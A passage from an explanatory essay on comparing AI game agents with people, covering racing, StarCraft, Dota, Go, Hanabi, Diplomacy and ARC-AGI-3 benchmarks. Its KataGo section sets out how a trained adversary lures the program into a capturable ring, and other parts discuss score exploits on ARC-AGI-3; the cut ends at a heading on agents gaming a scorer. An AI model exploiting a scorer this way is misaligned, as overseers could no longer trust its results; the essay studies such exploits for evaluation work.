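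*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) reports both the distance by which a driver beat the best opponent and the time spent in contact with other cars. The agent and a human champion each started last against 19 built-in drivers. On the Tokyo track, the agent won by more than the champion did. At Sarthe, the circuit of the Le Mans 24-hour race, it won by more than the champion in most comparisons but also spent more time touching other cars. The winning margins alone would not show this extra contact. The team had selected versions of the agent with less contact than the champion's worst race. This standard is lenient because the champion drove only three races per track.

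*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) counts an agent as finishing last if it spends too long in contact with other cars or off the course. The limits come from the worst of five newly trained GT Sophy agents, so those agents pass by definition, and the standard reflects another program's driving rather than what stewards would accept. Contact time also misses some unfair driving, because a driver can gain an unfair advantage without touching another car. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) gives the example of cutting in so that the car behind has to brake or risk a crash.

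Aggressiveness can also be an adjustable setting. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes Gran Turismo agents whose input includes a desired distance from other cars, in meters. They pass assertively when this distance is small and drive cautiously when it is large. These agents' finishing positions mean little unless the researchers also report the setting.

### Trackmania and real race cars

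Trackmania is a racing game in which players compete for the fastest time on short tracks, often winning by hundredths or thousandths of a second. Linesight, an open-source project, trained an agent that beat ten of twelve prestigious world records on the official tracks of Trackmania Nations Forever. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania’s untouchable record* reports that an agent trained by the YouTuber Yosh beat the human record of 23.79 seconds on A01, the series' well-known first track, by 0.04 seconds. On an earlier track, Yosh's agents kept hitting the walls and losing time, even after more training. The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him* reports that he eventually fixed this by adjusting the algorithm and the rewards, and that he then could not match the agent's consistency.

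Linesight's developers classify all their runs as tool-assisted and tell users not to submit them to the official leaderboards. This applies even when the agent takes an ordinary route, because whether a time belongs on Trackmania's leaderboards depends on who or what is driving. Human players look for unusual routes too. MeinMMO's *Player achieves impossible shortcut in Trackmania after 13 years* describes a jump that sends the car spinning through the air and, with perfect timing, back onto the track just before the finish. A person who managed it would be admired, although the same kind of trick looks suspicious in an agent.

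With real cars, autonomous systems are close to professional drivers but have not reliably passed them. At the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League in November 2025, the Technical University of Munich's car lapped in 59.13 seconds, while the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat took 57.5 (TUM, 2025). RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025) notes that autonomous cars had occasionally beaten human benchmark laps in qualifying. The league put the gap to a professional at about ten seconds in 2024 and 1.58 seconds in 2025. In later testing, the fastest autonomous lap came within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark by the racing driver Juju Noda (NTU Singapore, 2026). Cars can close the gap in lap time without driving more like people. At Fuji, the simulated agent's time barely changed when its path moved from its own line to the professional's.

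## Strategy games: reflexes, untested positions and private conventions

In strategy games, researchers report how often an agent beats people, or a rating calculated from those results. A win rate seems harder to inflate than a score, because the opponent is trying to stop the agent from winning. But it doesn't show how fast and precisely the agent could act, and it covers only the positions its opponents created. In cooperative games, the result also depends on the partner.

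### From wins to a rating

Like Elo ratings, those on the online ladder of the strategy game StarCraft II predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the probability that a player rated r beats an opponent rated r_i as

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

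where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Equal players each win half the time, and a player 568 points ahead should win 84% of games. To rate a newcomer, one plays some games against rated opponents and picks the r that makes the observed wins and losses most likely.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C even more often. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors and in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues saved many versions of their agents during training and found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among them, in which each version beat the next at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of these cycles included an "exploiter", an agent trained to find other agents' weaknesses. Only about 200 involved main agents alone. A rating that predicts results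 well against ordinary opponents can therefore fail completely against an exploiter.

### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and command up to hundreds of units in real time, so speed is a big advantage. In January 2019, DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019) that its agent of that name had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The matches were played in December 2018 on one map and with one of the game's three races, which was not the one TLO plays professionally.

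The main dispute was whether AlphaStar won through better decisions or through faster and more precise clicking. It averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that better decisions explained the wins. But an average over a whole game is weak evidence, because an agent can do little for minutes and then issue many precise commands in the battle that decides the game. Hot keys that issue commands rapidly also inflated TLO's figure. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

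AlphaStar also read a list of all visible units on the map, while a person has to move a camera and sees only one area in detail. DeepMind replied that the agent shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals did, and that a new version with a camera was almost as strong on an internal leaderboard. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera version in an exhibition game. That prototype had trained for only seven days, and one game isn't enough to show how much the wider view had helped.

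### The limits in the final version

For the version in the *Nature* paper, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's developer. The agent could make at most 22 different actions in five seconds, and it saw full details of enemy units only inside a movable camera window. It also played all three races. Like the steering limits in Gran Turismo, these rules exclude some play that is physically impossible for humans, but they don't impose all of a human player's physical limits on the agent.

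The action cap did not force AlphaStar to space its 22 actions evenly, so it could still act in short bursts. This time the researchers published both peaks and averages. Depending on the race, AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute in its online games, against 234 to 317 for people. At the 99.9th percentile, which captures the fastest moments, it reached 537 to 823 and people reached 789 to 1,663. Vinyals and colleagues still warn that the counts are hard to compare, since a computer can execute a different, exact action at every step. TLO wrote that the agent's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", though he had joined the team by then.

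Another experiment suggests that fast clicking alone doesn't explain the agents' strength. When the researchers trained agents under tighter action limits, the agents became much weaker, but looser limits also made them slightly weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions focus on refining small skirmishes instead of learning varied strategies. The researchers measured strength against other agents, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have fared against the faster ones.

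AlphaStar played anonymously on the European server and reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with its three races, above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 ranked players. This is superhuman compared with a typical ranked player, but not with the best one. To check their rating method, the researchers applied it to TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, higher than all three agents' ratings. By the formula above, he should beat the best agent about 54% of the time and the weakest about 81%.

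AlphaStar's final ratings rest on 30 new games per race against opponents who did not know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions do not directly measure whether someone could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five in Dota 2

OpenAI ran something closer to that test in Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent, OpenAI Five, which uses five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero.

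| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, final version | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units at once | Full detail only inside the camera window | All visible information at once |
| Reaction | 350 ms on average | About 110 ms of processing, plus an average wait of 370 ms between observations | 217 ms on average |
| Game | One race, one map | Three races, four maps | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed |
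| Result | 10–0 against two professionals | Above 99.8% of ranked players | 2–0 against the world champions |

Berner and colleagues compare the agent's reaction time of 217 milliseconds with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, and say that reliable figures for Dota professionals are hard to find. The agent's advantage is larger than this gap suggests, because it reacts that quickly at any point in a game, while a person may be looking elsewhere. A person must also click on things to learn facts that the agent receives at every step. However, Berner and colleagues think the hand-written scripts that chose the agent's purchases held it back.

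These advantages may have affected its strategy. Human players are often cautious when a hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five seemed to judge precisely when an attack with a weakened hero was worth the risk. Exact health figures and steady reactions presumably make such attacks safer for the agent than for a person copying them. OpenAI Five also moved heroes around the map more often than people do, which depends less on reflexes.

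After the agent beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019, OpenAI let the public play it for four days to find out whether creative opponents could consistently exploit it. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes before it really began. Excluding those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

The 42 losses came against only 29 of the 3,193 teams, so at least one team won more than once. A pooled win rate is a poor way to detect an exploit, because a team with a reliable trick would barely change it. Each team's wins, listed in order of play, would be more informative. Four days is also a short time to search for weaknesses. The Go program in the next example had been in public use for years before anyone found its worst weakness.

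### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores promising sequences of moves. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

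In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position. In the games themselves, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player.

Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. After KataGo was given a simple restriction on when it could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

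The second adversary is much harder to explain away. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps, but not nearly enough:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
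|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, at 4,096 visits per move, is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, so its results form a cycle that no rating can represent. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would alone place it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, while its games against amateurs would alone place it among beginners.

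People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other strong programs.

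Self-play is a likely reason the weakness survived. An agent training against a copy of itself mostly meets positions the copy would create. If both sides misjudge the result of building rings and surrounding them, neither has a reason to do so.

### Three defenses

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of the program's training games from positions that contain the attack. Networks trained this way learned to beat the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this defense and two others also withstand new adversaries.

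For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third defense used a different kind of neural network. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional. It processed the board by combining information from small local patches, so it might fail to recognize a large ring. They trained a new Go agent with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

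| Defense | New adversary's win rate | Visits by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these attacks still use a ring, but its size, its position and the stones inside it vary. Tseng and colleagues say a person would find every variant about equally easy to handle. This suggests that the defended networks learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general principle. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the final network of the arms race at 512 visits, although its training used less than 5% as much computing as the network's. The adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits.

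The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough variety of attacks might solve the problem, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

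Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so it is unclear how well the latest ones resist a new ring attack. The weakness persisted through every earlier round of fixes, so it may still be present.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in an official match in July 2026, apparently by ordinary good play but with a head start of two extra stones. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The extra stones were worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

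In the second game, 羊城晚报 reports, Shin chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less space to catch up. He won by 4.5 points, so KataGo had recovered most of the handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, and the match is consistent with that. Pelrine won with a nine-stone handicap against him by using a different kind of play, which a normal match doesn't test, so his wins don't make him stronger than Shin.

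Weak spots also turn up in games small enough for a computer to solve completely. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), agents trained by self-play in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero played Connect Four and Chomp strongly overall. But the researchers compared individual moves with perfect play and found that the agents gave up winning positions early in the game. The study covers only two small games, but its method is useful because it can find mistakes without an opponent able to exploit them.

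### Hanabi and the partner problem

Self-play causes a different problem when agents have to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards of five colors in the right order. Players can give each other only a limited number of hints about color or rank, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content.

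Two copies of an agent can agree on any code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. The code works between the copies, but a stranger will take the hint to be about blue cards.

Cross-play measures how much an agent depends on such codes. Researchers train several agents separately with the same method, changing only the random seed, and then pair them up. If J(i, j) is the average score when agent i plays with agent j, then for n agents

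$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(i,i) \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j)$$

A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means that each training run produced its own conventions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a strong self-play bot scored 23.99 with a copy of itself but 20.99 with bots that differed only in their random seed. The researchers had selected this bot for its cross-play scores, so many other bots presumably lost more points.

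The paper's remedy, other-play, discourages arbitrary codes during training. The rules of Hanabi treat all colors alike, so swapping the colors' names changes nothing important. Self-play maximizes J(π, π), the score of a policy π with its own copy. Other-play instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

where φ randomly renames the colors for one of the partners. If "blue" secretly means "play your first card", the code now fails most of the time, because the partner may receive the hint as "red". Only conventions that don't depend on the names survive.

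In a standard example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine identical levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Copies of an agent trained together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but two agents from separate training runs will probably choose different levers and earn nothing. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

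The other-play bot could also cooperate with human partners in a test with people who knew Hanabi but were not experts. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) later showed its limits more clearly in a three-player comparison. Other-play agents averaged 23.98 points with their own copies, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human play. Even the cross-play score therefore overestimated their performance with a humanlike partner by about five points. Off-belief learning, which begins with agents that use no conventions, did better with Clone Bot.

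A good result with one humanlike partner may not carry over to another. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) compares an off-belief agent with Hanabi programs written by Fable, an Anthropic model. The agent and the programs got similar results with one pair of test bots. With a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, the off-belief agent averaged 5.19 and Fable's program 14.87. When the researchers described the conventions to Fable, its program scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot gets when paired with a copy of itself. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the 2020 human test, because the newer study gives zero points to a team that loses all its lives, while the older one let the team keep its points.

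People have private conventions too, and someone who has never read the popular set of conventions would probably also do badly with that bot. A self-play score of 24 out of 25 reflects real skill at playing with a familiar partner, but it is misleading as evidence that the agent would be a good partner for a person. Whether pairing agents trained from different seeds of the same program is a demanding enough test is still an open question, raised in the title of *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026).

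### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game of conquest in which seven players write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal cooperation only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent trained without any human games.

DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. One agent built on human data lost by a wide margin against six copies of DORA, but one DORA among six agents built on human data did no better than average. A reader who saw only the result against six copies of DORA would conclude that DORA was much stronger.

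In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, however strange, if the players take both sides equally often. Self-play that gets close to an equilibrium is therefore enough, at least in theory. (An agent can be superhuman and still be far from an equilibrium, as KataGo is.) A seven-player game offers no such guarantee. It may have many equilibria, and an agent that has learned one may play badly with players who follow another, like a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right.

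*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a way to keep agents close to human conventions. Researchers first train a policy τ to imitate people, then look for a policy π that makes the following large:

$$\text{expected score}(\pi) - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as π's choices diverge from the human imitator's, and λ sets its weight. The agent pursues only the score when λ is zero and mostly imitates when λ is very large. The paper reports that earlier agents with such a penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, by a measure like move-matching in chess, and played much better. So in Diplomacy, an agent can stay close to human play without becoming a weaker player.

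AlphaStar's training used a similar penalty, partly because StarCraft is so complex that an agent exploring at random may never discover how to build and use an air force. In a smaller-scale experiment, agents trained without human data reached an internal rating of only 149, compared with 936 for pure imitation and 1,540 for the full method. This reliance on human data makes MaNa's remark that AlphaStar had "a very human style of gameplay" less surprising.

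### Move 37 and what people learned from it

Some non-human play is simply good. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked wrong to experts at the time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the move defied centuries of conventional wisdom and opened up new parts of the game to human players. AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, so the move also shows that an agent that first learns from human play can later depart from it.

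Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo and played novel moves more often. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) estimates the tension in a position by making small changes to the board and having KataGo predict again who will control each point. It concludes that AI has taught humans to handle complexity in the game. Go Magic says that AI has strongly influenced how Shin Jin-seo plays.

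When a Go program is used to rate human moves, part of any improvement may just come from people playing more like the program. The program's ratings can also be badly wrong, as they are with rings of stones. But the moves that professionals have taken from AI also have to work against other professionals, who study with the same programs and would punish a bad idea.

In a smaller example from StarCraft, training led AlphaStar to favor building more workers at a base than usual. TLO said after his match that the agent had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of.

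A strategy isn't necessarily good play just because people can learn it, since people also learned the ring attack. Good play differs from an exploit in how well it works when the opponent changes. The ring attack beats programs that misjudge rings, but the adversary that discovered it loses to amateurs. AlphaGo's unusual moves helped it beat one of the strongest players in the world, who had no comparable blind spot to exploit.

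## Language-model agents scored against people

Most of the agents discussed so far trained on a single game, some for the equivalent of decades of play, but language-model agents usually first encounter a task during the test. A program called a harness shows the model the current situation, carries out the action in its reply and repeats this until the task ends. Researchers have compared these agents with people by the moves they need, the points they score and the research code they write. Like a human-normalized score (HNS), each of these measures reduces a run to one number.

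### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions give no advantage. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable objects so that players could not rely on outside knowledge (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

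ARC Prize scores a player by how few actions it needs to finish each level. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent takes, then, before a cap described below,

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions to finish a level and the model takes 20, its efficiency is one half, which is squared to give a level score of 25%. If it takes 100 actions, it scores 1%, and if it never finishes the level, it scores zero. Without the squaring, the model that took 20 actions would score 50%, which the designers thought too generous.

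Each level's weight in a game's score equals its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. An agent that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. The final score is the average over all games. The formula has no random-play baseline, but random play would score close to zero because the designers rejected levels that random moves solve too often, though they tolerated some luck on the introductory ones.

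This scoring rule prevents several of the problems seen in Atari. A loop of small rewards earns nothing, since extra actions only lower the score, and holding down one key won't solve a puzzle. Memorized moves would still work, because the games are deterministic. ARC Prize published a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize therefore bases its official scores on private games.

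ARC Prize also caps an agent's score on each level at 115%. In the paper's example, people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds an exploit that takes two. Without the cap, the ratio of 10 would outweigh the agent's other results, much as one huge score can dominate a mean HNS. (The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Even with the cap, the exploit earns the agent the highest possible score for that level.

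### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize originally set the human baseline, h, at the second-lowest number of actions among the people tested and capped the score for each level at 100%. In April 2026 it changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30 actions, the change raises the baseline from 10 to 14, so the score of a model that takes 14 actions rises from 51% to 100%.

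ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the baseline and the score cap. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a strict baseline partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one would still score below 100%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point at the time. They made the baseline easier to beat, unlike the Atari researchers' switch to world records.

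Under the new cap, a score of 100% doesn't strictly mean that an agent matched or beat the median player on every level, although ARC Prize says it does. An agent that gets 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. Under the old cap, 100% did mean matching or beating the baseline, which was then the second-best player, on every level.

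ARC Prize picks "the median player" from only the people who finished the level, and if their number is even, it takes the slower of the middle two. On the public game sp80, 12 people played and two finished, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level. Across all 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. A typical tester, scored like a model, would get far less than 100%, because unfinished levels would count as zero.

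### GPT-6 Astra in two test setups

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. In the other setup, the harness uses OpenAI features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at different reasoning-effort settings.

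| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. Many news reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's harness with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard one. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

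OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about whether to test models with a common setup. The Decoder reported that OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own features and argued that a benchmark never tests a model apart from the technical setup, or harness, around it. ARC Prize defended a common setup because it allows fair comparisons between companies. It also had evidence that a harness can raise a model's score on one game without helping on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

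The setup that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers did not forget their thoughts after each move and OpenAI did not write its features for these games. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models with one another. ARC Prize now reports both.

Later models have scored at or near 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on November 17, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the setup, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to Astra's result with OpenAI's features, so these scores probably didn't come from the standard setup. Many models still score far lower, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose October version scored 5.81%.

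### How Astra saved moves

At maximum effort, in the setup with OpenAI's features, Astra was superhuman on the chosen measure. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after learning to solve the games. It now thinks that a frontier model, once it understands the rules, usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

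Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model can work through hundreds of possible moves before making one without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose this rule because it wanted to measure how much experience of a new game a player needs, not how much computing. But a level's action count combines the moves used to discover the rules with the moves used to carry out the solution. An agent can save actions by learning the rules from fewer experiments or by calculating a shorter route once it knows them, and only the first is evidence of faster learning.

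The testers also had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid them around $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes on a game. Thinking used up their time, and there was no penalty for extra moves. People and models received the same short prompt, which gave winning as the goal and did not mention efficiency. These incentives may explain some of Astra's advantage, but they are unlikely to explain all of a 50% difference.

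Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. In a compact shorthand of its own, it recorded where objects were, which rules it had worked out and what it planned to do next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two colored mechanisms. Another note gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces.

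Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, did this before Astra. The Decoder reported that it had translated tasks into algebraic notation and written equations for reflections. The notation is hard to call non-human, because a person with pencil and paper might invent something similar, and the testers had no scratch pad. The notes are also an incomplete record. The highest scores come from the setup that preserves Astra's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize can't read that reasoning, so this is also the setup in which it is hardest to tell how the model played.

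In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program that found routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened. This approach is different in kind from the way the testers played, but the programs work only if Astra has understood the rules correctly, so it isn't an exploit. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and does not compare them directly with people's results.

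### Learn2Play Bench and the choice of people

ARC-AGI-3 tests a player's first attempt at a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve over repeated attempts at the same game. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Players get five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest.

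For each game, Li and colleagues divide the player's points by a reference score that is not a human result. For 14 of the 20 games, it is the best possible score. The benchmark puts people and agents on the same scale, but anyone who wants to call an agent superhuman must still decide which people to compare it with. OpenCode and Claude Code in the table are harnesses that let a model use files and run programs.

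| Player | Peak score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| Top three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead of the top three people and slightly behind the best one. Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still beat the agents, but the comparison favors people. They picked the best of 21 to 30 participants by peak score, separately for each game, so the top row does not describe any single person. An agent's peak score is the average of its peaks in three trials, not the best of the three. By average score over all attempts, both Opus models are well ahead of this composite human. Ten of the eleven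 models tested in OpenCode beat the average participant. The participants were college students, who could not use code or AI tools.

Similar total scores also hide different strengths. The best people beat Opus 5.5 at GemForge, in which players find recipes for valuable gems. Opus 5.5 did better than they did at Model Auditor, in which players predict the outputs of an unknown machine. Opus 5 solved Model Auditor in one trial by writing a program to fit equations to the machine's behavior. The two people with the highest peak scores in that game almost stopped testing the machine after their first few attempts.

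Ten of the games change their characters, objects or layout on each attempt but keep the underlying rule, which can reveal when a player is relying on the wrong cue. In Poisoner, players choose dishes for a king with hidden tastes. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in several attempts, even though the king had rejected dishes in that position. Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and applied the rule to new menus, repeatedly scoring 100. Li and colleagues also compared these games with unchanging versions and found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast when the details changed, while Opus 5's rate of improvement fell by only about a seventh.

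### Repetition and recovery

Li and colleagues also compared behavior directly, but with Claude Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5. For each of the ten games that stay the same on every attempt, they compared the top three people with Opus 5 under six methods of remembering past attempts.

To measure repetition, they matched the sequences of actions in consecutive attempts. If the sequences have lengths |a| and |b| and the matching stretches contain M actions in total, then

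$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

Two ten-action attempts that share eight actions in matching stretches have a similarity of 0.8. Average similarity was 0.66 for the agents and 0.54 for the people, so the agents repeated themselves more. Li and colleagues also found that after their score fell, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33.3%), and agents in 52 of 238 (21.8%).

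One GemForge run with a different harness shows how repetition can limit an agent. After a failed attempt to combine gems, Opus 5 made a rule never to combine gems of that level again. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points in a game where 791 are possible. A person who reached 426 by a different route on each attempt would get the same score but might be more likely to find a better plan.

The evidence that people explore more is suggestive at best. Li and colleagues selected the people for their high peaks, which favors players who set new personal bests. One of the six agent methods keeps no memory between attempts, so it can't deliberately try something new. The observations are not independent, because several come from the same person or run, but even if they were, chance alone would produce a difference in recovery at least this large about one time in nine. Li and colleagues call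 the comparison descriptive. An agent with a similarity of 0.66 could be repeating actions because it is stuck or because it has found a good plan.

### RE-Bench and gaming the scorer

METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do, has a set of machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. In each task, the agent starts with code that works but leaves plenty of room for improvement. METR rescales the result s so that the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1:

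$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

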